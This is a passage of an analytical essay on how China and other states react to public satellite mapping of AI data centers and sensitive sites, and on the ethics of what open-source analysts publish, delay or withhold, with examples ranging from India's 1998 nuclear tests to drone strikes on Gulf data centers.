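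## What does China learn from being mapped, and how does it respond?

China probably learns little from a public map about where its data centers are or whether anyone is photographing them. It can learn more about how analysts recognize the sites, which Chinese documents helped them, and how far off their estimates are. The closest precedent for a reaction is from 2023, when Beijing restricted foreign access to Chinese databases, reportedly in part because American think tanks had used such sources to study the Chinese military's AI chips. There is no good evidence that China has hidden an AI data center because of a published satellite image, and its companies and local governments still advertise new ones.

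### What can a site's owner learn?

*Commercial Satellite Imagery and the CTBT Verification Process* (Gupta and Pabian 1998) points out that American satellites were following China's nuclear tests in the 1960s. Chinese planners must therefore assume that Washington has pictures of every large campus. When an open-source analysis of a site is published, they also learn that people without security clearances have noticed it and can talk to journalists and congressional staff.

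China can learn more from the analysts' methods. Epoch AI explains on its Horinger page why it thinks each building is running, so Huawei could find out which features of its roofs the analysts examine. But Huawei could also buy the same images and study its own campus, as Gupta and Pabian expected governments to do at nuclear test sites to work out how to conceal their activity. Huawei would then mainly lack Epoch AI's interpretation of the images, much of which is ordinary cooling engineering.

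The page also gives a rough idea of how often Epoch AI checks the site. It lists seven high-resolution images, and its timeline has no entry between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026. Epoch AI might have missed something that Huawei built and removed in those nine months. Readers can't tell from that gap how often secret American satellites pass over Horinger.

A government that wanted to stop leaks would find the sources the most useful part of a published analysis. Epoch AI, for example, relies on a local government's completion notice to date the opening of Building 2. Deleting such a notice would be much easier than hiding a row of cooling towers.

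Unlike Epoch AI, Huawei knows how many chips it installed and what share of the racks it uses, so it can also tell whether the estimate of 81,000 H100 equivalents is too high or too low. If public estimates were consistently half the true figure, Huawei would have a good reason not to correct them. It still wouldn't know how far off the classified estimate was.

### The database restrictions of 2023

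In March 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), told data providers to restrict foreign access to records including company registrations, patents, procurement documents and academic journals, according to a digest by the American Foreign Policy Council. The financial data company Wind stopped giving foreign customers some of its company data, and the academic database CNKI limited access for foreign universities.

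On May 7 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that research by American think tanks had alarmed senior Chinese officials and was part of the reason for the restrictions, according to a summary in the Taipei Times (2023). One report that had caught Beijing's attention was "Silicon Twist", published in June 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). "Silicon Twist" analyzed thousands of purchasing records to study how China's armed forces got American-designed chips for training AI, and described steps Washington could take to cut off the supply.

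The restrictions are well documented. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* confirms that the center received notice of changes to its CNKI access that March, as many university libraries did. The motive is much less certain. CSET's spokeswoman said the center had no insight into what had triggered the restrictions. *Statement from CNAS Vice President Paul Scharre on Chinese Data Restriction* (Scharre, 2023), from another think tank the Journal named, attributed the explanation to the Journal's reporting. All these accounts of the motive therefore rely on one newspaper's unnamed sources.

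Beijing was already moving in this direction. In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) found a 2018 analysis on the website of China's state secrets agency warning that foreign open-source intelligence, including Bellingcat's work, could reveal secrets by combining harmless pieces of data. In 2022 China's cabinet called for measures against such leaks from government information. The CAC cited cybersecurity reviews when it restricted CNKI.

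The think tanks probably sped up a policy that already had other causes. Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, read the Journal's report similarly and quoted its view that the wider campaign was meant to control narratives about China. The nine-month gap between "Silicon Twist" and the CAC's notices fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Brussee describes another case, from 2022, in which the UN's human rights office drew on Chinese government websites for a report on Xinjiang. After the report was published, the authorities took several of the sources offline and later put them back without the sensitive parts. Editing like this could mislead analysts more than deletion does, because a data center notice that no longer mentioned the number of chips would still look complete.

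Research on Chinese compute continued after the 2023 restrictions. Two years later, Strider and SCSP could still identify 207 computing centers from Chinese-language sources, although Strider also had proprietary data. But the restrictions threatened the kind of evidence that is hardest to replace, because procurement records can show who bought which chips, but satellite images can't.

### Blocked websites and warnings about spies

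Foreign researchers also have trouble opening Chinese government websites. Brussee tested all 13,508 of them from 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible. About 10% explicitly blocked foreign users, and most of the other failures seemed to come from slow or fragmented networks. So when an analyst in Washington can't open a city's page about a data center, the cause is more likely to be a bad connection than secrecy.

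The deliberate blocking is concentrated in certain provinces and cities because local officials respond differently to Beijing's general pressure on cybersecurity. They can't easily require users to register with a Chinese phone number, as some private databases do, because government information has to reach citizens who may have no phone. Beijing also uses this information to fight corruption and check whether local officials are carrying out policy, so complete secrecy would make China harder for its own leaders to govern.

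China has also made foreigners' questions riskier to answer. In April 2023 it passed a counter-espionage law that expanded what the authorities could treat as spying. Since July 2023 the Ministry of State Security has published warnings on WeChat. Its first post called for a "people's defense line" against espionage, according to The Soufan Center's *Declassified Intelligence as a Foreign Policy Tool in Great Power Competition* (2024).

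Some of the warnings describe work that looks much like research. According to Global Times (2025), the ministry has said that spies pose as scholars, consultants and journalists, and has warned of "crowdsourced espionage", in which a foreign agency splits its collection into small, harmless-looking tasks for people who don't know the purpose. Analysts of compute also combine harmless-looking pieces of information, such as a building notice and a photograph of a roof, though they publish the result.

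The reported warnings concern foreign intelligence agencies, and their examples are military sites and weather, seismic and marine data. None mentions AI data centers. Still, Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* concludes that the ministry wants to instill suspicion of foreigners, and an engineer who has read such posts may refuse to discuss a server hall with a foreigner. The warnings can't stop anyone from buying satellite images, so they are likely to make foreign researchers rely more on those images and less on people who know which chips a data center contains.

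### Leaving the supercomputer rankings

China has revealed less about its fastest supercomputers than about many of its AI data centers. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their scores on a standard test called Linpack, which owners run and report themselves. In 2017 China had 202 machines on the list and the United States had 143, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*.

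By 2022 China had prototypes of three exascale computers, which can perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second. The TOP500's organizers had received no Linpack results for two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates China's withdrawal from the TOP500 to 2017. That seems too early, because China still had more machines on the 2022 list than any other country.

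China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers omits the exascale machines too. Its total was 1.398 exaflops in 2023 and 1.406 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. Adding just one exascale machine would have increased the 2024 total by about 70%. (Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, so these figures can't be converted to H100 equivalents.)

The usual explanation for the halt in Chinese submissions to the TOP500 supercomputer list is fear of sanctions. A Chinese scientist involved in the submissions said they had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States, according to South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said Chinese colleagues had told him they were not allowed to submit. He also said that Beijing feared tougher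 American action if it boasted about its machines, according to Asia Financial.

US export restrictions had also made the latest hardware harder to get, which may explain some of the decline in Chinese entries. But they don't explain why China left out machines it had already built.

China could easily keep quiet about its supercomputers because the TOP500 depends on owners to volunteer their results. Its silence didn't convince outsiders that the machines were slow. Dongarra said that China had computers faster than the American machines at the top of the list. He may be right, but nobody outside China can check without test results.

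China's National Data Administration still publishes a national total for AI computing, which makes the country look strong without exposing a particular owner to sanctions. Naming a specific machine and its chips is riskier for the owner, especially if the chips are foreign.

### What India learned from a photograph

India's nuclear program is the best-known precedent for teaching a country to hide from satellites. In late 1995, American satellites spotted apparent preparations for an underground test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph of the site to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned against a test, according to declassified records published by Burr (2013). India held off until May 11 and 13, 1998, when it tested under a new government and American intelligence agencies gave no warning.

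Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that India learned what to conceal from Wisner's photograph. Before the 1998 tests, crews worked at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place by dawn. They hid the shafts under camouflage netting and the cables under sand and plants. Visiting scientists used false identities and wore military fatigues so that they would look like ordinary maintenance staff in satellite images.

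American analysts had watched the cables closely in 1995, and one official email was titled "The Mystery of the Cables Continues." But Clark says Wisner's images showed the movement of vehicles and test equipment, so it isn't clear that India learned about the cables from him.

Others make a weaker claim. In a report for Congress, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, Best (1998) wrote only that the American protest "may have" given India some insight into US capabilities. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official inquiry, thought disclosures by the ambassador and the press had probably done a little damage. The New York Times had reported the preparations on December 15, 1995, following a lead from an expert outside government.

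India also had public analysis to learn from. *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert* (Gupta and Pabian, 1997) is an 88-page study of what commercial images, news reports and scientific articles revealed about the Pokhran test site. The images that Gupta and Pabian later published in their essay on the test ban treaty showed new security perimeters and vehicle tracks around the crater from India's first test. One of those images came from an Indian satellite, so India could already see how Pokhran looked from space. There is no evidence that Indian officials used the study to plan their concealment.

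Disclosure can't fully explain the surprise, since the United States also failed to predict India's first test in 1974, according to the National Security Archive. In 1998 the agencies checked Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and Jeremiah said that one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. Indian leaders gave reassuring answers, and analysts found it hard to believe that a government would accept the economic cost of testing.

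After the tests, ten analysts spent about five days re-examining the evidence and found signs that might have pointed to a test. India's concealment therefore worked against thin, distracted monitoring but might not have withstood a determined effort. Clark also claims that India staged missile preparations elsewhere to draw the satellites away, but Jeremiah gave that report little credence. When asked whether American failure or Indian secrecy was more responsible, he said "about equal."

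Showing India the photograph may also have done some good. According to Best, many observers credited the American protest with stopping the 1995 test. Burr, however, writes that Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had allowed the preparations but was not going to go through with the test.

The comparison with data centers is loose. Wisner showed India what a secret American system could see and what American officials thought was important, whereas Epoch AI publishes its reading of images that anyone can buy. India's new government also had to hide its work for only about seven weeks, from taking office in late March until the first explosion, while a data center takes years to build and then runs for years.

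### What is costly to hide?

The features of a data center differ greatly in how hard they are to conceal:

| Feature | What it helps analysts estimate | Difficulty of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and large new buildings | Location and construction dates | Very high |
| Cooling equipment | IT power | High, because the heat has to leave |
| Power lines and substations | Total power | High |
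| Notices, ceremonies and press releases | Location, owner and dates | Low, but the owner loses publicity |
| Identity of the tenant | Who uses the compute | Low, and often secret already |
| Type of chip | Compute | Low, because roofs hide it anyway |

An owner can move some cooling equipment indoors, but air or water still has to carry the heat out of the building. The owner could also spread the chips across many ordinary buildings, but that would suit answering users' questions better than a large training run, in which thousands of chips need fast connections to one another.

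Secrecy would therefore damage public estimates of chips more than estimates of power. Among the five Chinese sites on Epoch AI's map, estimated compute per megawatt already varies threefold because the assumed chips differ. If Huawei stopped publishing specifications and local officials stopped mentioning accelerator cards, analysts could still estimate a campus's megawatts, but they would know even less about how much computing that power could support.

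Owners can also make a site look bigger than it is, most cheaply with an announcement. One report suggests that the Horinger campus could eventually have 50 buildings, under a second phase that Epoch AI calls unconfirmed and leaves out of its forecast. The five AI buildings in the forecast would together hold 141,000 H100e. If all 50 were similar, the campus would hold:

$$50 \times \frac{141{,}000}{5} \approx 1.4 \text{ million H100e}$$

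A single unconfirmed report could make Horinger look almost as big as Colossus 2, which grew from about 1.1 million H100e in August 2026 to roughly 1.5 million by the end of November. A careless analyst could turn that report into a headline even if no one in China had tried to deceive anyone.

Exaggerating capacity physically would cost more, because someone would have to buy cooling equipment for empty halls. But a site can look the same without any intent to deceive if its owner finishes the building and can't get enough chips for it.

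Local officials who want credit for attracting investment have reason to exaggerate computing capacity, as do companies looking for customers. Beijing might also like Washington to believe that export controls have failed. But companies that have smuggled chips or fear sanctions have reason to disclose as little as possible. There is no publicly documented case of a decoy AI data center in China, so ordinary boasting is the more realistic concern for now.

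### Why do they still advertise?

The local notice about Horinger's Building 2 would be odd to publish if Beijing were seriously trying to hide its AI data centers. It appeared around September 23, 2026, more than three years after the database restrictions, and described the filing as "a critical step" toward operation. The campus had also begun with an official ceremony.

This is good evidence that China has no effective general ban on publicizing such projects, but weaker evidence that it doesn't mind foreigners mapping them. In early June 2026 Epoch AI's website had a page for only one Chinese site, and Cottier and Bye's article on Horinger appeared in November. Whoever wrote the September notice had probably never seen Epoch AI's estimate. The database restrictions came nine months after "Silicon Twist". With a similar delay, a reaction could still come in 2027.

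Strider and SCSP's list is a slightly better test, because it came out in June 2025 and relied heavily on Chinese announcements. Local governments were still publishing such announcements more than a year later. Either the list didn't worry Beijing much, or the pressure to attract investment outweighed the worry.

Chinese companies are also selective about what they advertise. VNET publicized its campus, but Epoch AI could only speculate that ByteDance was the tenant. The report of Z.ai's one-gigawatt site came from an unnamed person. Owners seem willing to publicize land, buildings and investment but say less about who uses the machines. If that pattern holds, outsiders will keep finding the sites fairly easily but will struggle to tell which matter most.

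### What can China see in America?

Public mapping reveals more about the United States than about China. Most of the data centers in Epoch AI's database are American, and American permits include details that Chinese notices lack. A Chinese analyst can download the database for free and learn which American developers have the largest clusters, how quickly the sites are growing and how their owners cool them.

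China has its own means of checking data centers by satellite. MizarVision, a Chinese firm that tracks American forces in satellite images, could apply similar methods to data centers, which are much easier to follow because they don't move. US officials have also accused Chinese entities of supplying Iran with sharp images of an air base in Jordan, which suggests that Chinese suppliers can get good images of sites far from China. There seems to be no public Chinese study of an American AI campus as detailed as Epoch AI's work on Horinger. Chinese analysts have less need to publish one because Americans have already published studies of their own campuses.

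Gupta and Pabian expected governments outside the nuclear test ban treaty to study the established powers' test sites, both to learn how to run a test and to check whether those powers were keeping their promises. Similarly, a Chinese company could use pictures of Colossus 2 to study its construction, and Chinese officials could use them to check xAI's claims about its size.

The United States also restricts some information. Brussee notes that it has blocked internet users in mainland China and Hong Kong from a range of government and military websites. But many state and local offices issue data center permits, and American citizens use these records to challenge polluting projects. Closing the records to China would also deny them to people who live near the data centers.

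### Does being seen make either side safer?

Supporters of openness argue that governments fear the worst when they can't see what their rivals are doing. Responding to the database restrictions, Paul Scharre said transparency helps the United States and China manage the risks of their competition. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) warned that refusing dialogue increases the risk of miscalculation and even conflict.

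CSET researchers similarly argued in Time that cutting off data would strengthen analysts who are paid to plan for the worst and commentators who have little evidence. These writers work for institutions that stood to lose access, but the argument is plausible. For example, a credible estimate that Huawei's largest known campus, Horinger, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in August 2026 makes it harder to claim that the campus rivals America's.

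One of their historical examples shows the limits of the argument. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials treated Baghdad's reported acquisition of 100,000 aluminum tubes as evidence of a nuclear program. They knew about the tubes but misjudged their purpose. A map of data centers could lead to the same mistake, because it shows how much computing a building might support but not whether the tenant is training a military model or ranking videos.

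Beijing also has reason to doubt that openness will be rewarded. CSET used Chinese purchasing records to study the army's chips and then described how Washington could cut them off. Better information may have made American policy more accurate, but from China's perspective it increased the risk of sanctions. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept the argument for mutual visibility unless they get something in return, such as confidence that Washington won't use each disclosure to tighten controls.

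Accurate information can also encourage a race. When the New York Times revealed in 1995 that India was preparing for a nuclear test, the State Department worried that Pakistan would respond, and wanted China to urge Pakistan to show restraint. Pakistan didn't test a weapon until 1998, when it responded to actual Indian tests 17 days after the first explosions. Chinese planners who see the true size of Colossus 2 may likewise decide to build faster, even though nobody has exaggerated the threat.

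The danger of helping an enemy choose targets is harder to judge. A data center is a large, fixed building, and China and the United States can each find the other's with their own satellites. A public map would help a weaker state or a group of saboteurs more, especially if it showed which buildings hold the AI chips. At Horinger, analysts had to separate the AI buildings from the rest to avoid overstating the campus's compute, and an attacker without their expertise could use their findings.

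## What should analysts publish, delay or withhold?

Analysts who map Chinese data centers can usually publish a site's location, images and their calculations, because the owner and both governments already know where it is. They have more reason to withhold documents that could get someone in China punished and fresh images of sites in a war zone. Drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, but there is no evidence that Iran used a public map to find them.

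### Three positions

Supporters of full publication want others to be able to check the work. Jeffrey Lewis, whose team found the Yumen silos, has said that people once had to believe whatever their government told them, and that this is how America got the Iraq War. He expects "a robust public debate" about other countries' weapons to produce better policies, according to the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022), a study of ethics in open-source work on security. Debate also exposes errors, as when Kulacki traced the Georgetown tunnel study's figure of 3,000 warheads to a single internet post, which was possible only because he could find the Chinese sources behind it.

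Epoch AI publishes nearly everything. It gives its formulas and error ranges, names its image suppliers, and labels the cooling and power equipment in its images. Its methodology does not include a policy on withholding a site or a source.

Supporters of selective publication think some true findings do more harm than good. In February 2019 an analyst found satellite evidence that an Indian missile strike had missed a terrorist camp in Pakistan, although India claimed to have destroyed it. The analyst withheld the finding for fear of making war more likely, according to the Stanley Center (2021). Someone at another organization told the center that their group's mission was peace and stability, "so we choose not to publish some things."

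An analyst can often withhold one detail instead of the whole finding. One interviewee worried that pointing out a flaw visible in a photograph of a North Korean missile would tell the engineers what to fix. That analyst could still describe the missile without mentioning the flaw, but readers would then have to trust the analyst about whatever is missing.

Supporters of government restriction start from the interests of intelligence agencies, which want to keep signatures, the features that give a target away, secret for as long as possible so that the target doesn't learn to hide them. An outsider who explains how to spot a sanctions-evasion network could ruin an operation without knowing it existed. Agencies also have procedures for deciding what to disclose, and one interviewee said there was "no comparable system" outside government. A paper from the Stanley Center (2022) argues that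 outsiders can conduct intelligence activity using only open sources, which makes the lack of procedures harder to excuse.

But governments can also use restrictions to hide embarrassing facts. After Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in response to the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, the US administration said the attacks had missed. An analyst who looked at the images thought Iran had hit the targets it said it would hit. Withholding those images would have protected the administration's account, along with any military secrets in them.

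The case for restricting information about most Chinese data centers is weak. Their owners hold opening ceremonies, and European companies sell satellite images of the sites, so even a shutter-control order to American companies would hide little.

These stories show what the dilemmas are like but not how common they are. In the summer of 2020, the Stanley Center interviewed 20 analysts and eight journalists, nearly all of whom worked on nuclear weapons or international security. It partly fictionalized some accounts to protect people's identities.

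### Codes written for other work

Analysts overwhelmingly told the Stanley Center that they did not use an ethical framework, and most said that none suited their work. Open Nuclear Network (ONN), which studies nuclear risks using public information, had just published its *Code Of Ethics* (2020). The code's requirements all suit research on compute: staff must weigh the public's need for information against possible harm, correct mistakes prominently and publish the materials needed to replicate quantitative work.

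Three of ONN's other rules fit data centers badly. Under one, staff should avoid publishing information that escalates conflict. This rule makes sense two days after a missile strike, when an analyst can see how a finding might lead to retaliation. But an estimate of Huawei's computing capacity might lead Washington to tighten or loosen export controls over months or years. An analyst can't predict which, so the rule gives almost no guidance.

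ONN staff must also never solicit information that may jeopardize the security of "an individual or an organisation." Someone who asks which company bought smuggled chips deliberately jeopardizes that company. ONN also tells staff not to favor one party, but SCSP, which compiled the longest public list of Chinese sites, exists to strengthen America's position in AI.

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote the *Berkeley Protocol* to help investigators of war crimes and other violations of international law gather material that a court might accept. A blog post, *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), says the protocol "reads like a law" and is of little use to reporters. Compute analysts would have similar trouble with the protocol's principle of data minimization, which favors collecting relevant items by hand over gathering material in bulk. An analyst who wants a national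 total needs as many notices as possible, including hundreds about small sites.

Other parts of the protocol are more useful. Investigators should preserve online material before someone deletes or edits it, as Chinese authorities have done with other government pages. They should also watch for the "mosaic effect," in which pieces of data that are harmless separately identify a person when combined. For example, an official's name in a building notice is harmless until a foreign analyst connects the notice to restricted chips.

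None of these codes directly covers commercial secrets, and the tenant's identity is often the most valuable secret at a data center. Epoch AI named ByteDance as the owner of the chips at VNET's campus but labeled the attribution speculative. If the guess is wrong, readers who ignore the label could blame ByteDance for someone else's chips. In a sanctions case described to the Stanley Center, researchers were confident enough to name a company's sole shareholder but still wondered afterward whether they should have.

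The center also found that analysts tended to answer questions about ethics by describing how carefully they checked their facts. Epoch AI's methodology likewise covers error at length but doesn't address harm to people. Epoch AI says it sometimes uses video and thermal images taken by drones, though it doesn't say it has done so in China. Anyone who flew a drone over a Huawei campus there for a foreign research group could plausibly face a spying charge. The omission may not matter much in the United States, where most of Epoch AI's sites are.

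### One tender, four choices

Suppose an analyst finds a tender on a county website in Inner Mongolia. The county is seeking bids for cooling equipment for a 150-megawatt computing hall that no foreign researcher has reported. The tender mentions Huawei chips and gives the name and phone number of the official handling the bids.

The analyst could use the ratio from Huawei's Horinger campus, about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt of IT power. The result depends on whether the 150 megawatts is IT power or total power, which Epoch AI usually assumes is 1.4 times as large:

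$$\text{IT power: } 150 \times 480 = 72{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

$$\text{Total power: } \frac{150}{1.4} \times 480 \approx 51{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

Publishing the tender would let other researchers argue about which figure is right. They would benefit most, along with congressional staff and foreign officials who could cite the document. The analyst would get the credit. The hall's owner and its suppliers might face sanctions.

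The county official could lose much more. One analyst told the Stanley Center about pointing out a frame that a North Korean censor had failed to blur. The analyst was "pretty sure" the censor got into deep trouble. China isn't North Korea, and posting tenders is part of the official's job. But the Ministry of State Security has spent years warning about foreign spies posing as scholars, and an investigator might want someone to blame. Blacking out the name would protect the official from strangers abroad but not from the county government, which knows who posted the tender. Other researchers could also lose access to tenders if Beijing responded by restricting them, as it restricted databases in 2023.

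**Publishing only the capacity** would protect the official better if the analyst rounded the figure and named no county. Legislators would learn that northern China had another 50,000 to 70,000 H100e. But nobody could check whether the hall existed, and another analyst who later found it might count its capacity a second time.

**Telling an agency first** could prevent serious harm. An analyst tracking a terrorist group in Africa came across a US and allied military operation, told a contact, and agreed not to publish. If the tender had mentioned smuggled Nvidia chips instead of Huawei chips, a private warning might have let investigators act before the seller could destroy the records.

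If an analyst checked with the agency before publishing a finding about an ordinary Huawei hall, the agency would gain a lead, but the public might never see the finding, because officials could ask for silence without explaining why. One analyst found an apparent expansion of Iran's nuclear program and checked with officials, who clearly wanted a delay. The analyst published anyway, and international inspectors still got access to the site. This one case can't show whether the outcome was lucky or the officials were too cautious.

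This choice poses the greatest risk to people in China. The official would have unknowingly given information to a foreign intelligence agency, and if that became known, other foreign researchers would look more like the spies the ministry warns about.

Waiting does little harm because data centers take so long to build. The analyst could save a copy of the tender and order a satellite image to see whether construction had started. Nearly half the data centers on Strider and SCSP's list had only been announced, so the hall might never be built. But in the meantime, legislators might vote on an export bill without the information, and a rival might publish before the analyst does. Several people told the Stanley Center that they felt pressure to publish first, and some feared that a less careful analyst would get the story wrong.

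The analyst should probably wait for an image that shows construction, then publish the location, the image and the calculation. The analyst should say that an unpublished local document supports the power figure, and ask a researcher at another organization to check it in confidence. Claiming to have found the hall in satellite images would be a lie. This approach reduces the risk to the county official but doesn't remove it, because Chinese officials might still guess that the document was the tender.

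If the county had already advertised the hall at a public ceremony, the analyst would have little reason to hide anything in the tender except the official's name and phone number. Secrecy matters much more if someone in China sent the tender privately, perhaps because the website blocked foreign users. The UN guidelines classify information obtained by communicating with another internet user as closed source. The analyst should publish nothing that could be traced to the sender, even if that makes the estimate impossible to check.

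### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Early on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the attacks on its status page, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*. More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Fires had damaged the buildings, and the water used to put them out did even more harm.

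Later accounts treat Iran's strikes on data centers as deliberate, though its intent was unclear at first. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the sites serve its military as well as civilian customers. On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets" and accused them of helping to plan and track military targets, according to MGR Online's *วิเคราะห์คำขู่ "อิหร่าน" เล็งทำลายศูนย์ข้อมูล AI สตาร์เกต 30,000 ล้านดอลล์ใน UAE*. Iran's stated reason for threatening the companies was therefore their military role, which is unrelated to public maps.

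Iran has used satellite images in a threat. On April 3, the Guards released a video that zoomed in on an apparently empty patch of desert near Abu Dhabi. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google," according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*. The video then switched to a simulated night-vision view of what it presented as Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI data center planned for OpenAI, according to Republic World's *Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google*. A spokesman threatened "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States struck Iranian power plants.

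The video shows that Iran knew where the site was, or wanted people to think it did, but doesn't show how Iran found out. The project was already public, because Emirati leaders had unveiled the wider complex in front of President Trump in May 2025. Google's picture may simply have been too old to show the construction.

None of these reports says that a public map or commercial image guided the March strikes. The damaged sites were ordinary cloud facilities, much smaller than the AI campuses that Epoch AI mostly tracks. Data centers don't move, so even a year-old picture would have been enough to find one. Planet's restrictions on images of the region began five days after the strikes, and Iran reportedly had Chinese suppliers anyway.

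Fresh images are more sensitive than locations because they can show an attacker what it missed. On August 3 the Russian site SecurityLab reported that satellites had recorded new damage to data centers in Bahrain. Such images let outsiders check what companies and governments say about an attack, but they could also help Iran decide whether to strike again. Delaying publication by a week or two would reduce that risk without hiding the damage permanently. There is no similar reason to delay images of a Chinese campus in peacetime.

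Analysts could also be careful about what they label in the images they publish. Epoch AI's picture of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, outlines the substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment that Epoch uses to estimate the site's power. The same outlines would show a saboteur which equipment the computers depend on. Iran's armed forces can presumably recognize a substation without labels, so leaving them off a picture of a Gulf site would hinder amateurs more than it would hinder a military.

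The sites that analysts could map are already changing. The Emirates is revising its plans for the five-gigawatt complex, six people told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At the estimated cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would have put at least $250 billion of equipment in one place, within 200 miles of Iran. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new plan is for a network of smaller, hardened sites. Officials have also suggested building underground.

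Iran has continued its threats. In October its state broadcaster, Press TV, warned in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) that further American attacks could endanger data centers and undersea cables across the region. If the Emirates does scatter and bury its data centers, analysts will find them harder to locate and measure, and Iran's drones will have done more to cause that than any published map is known to have done.
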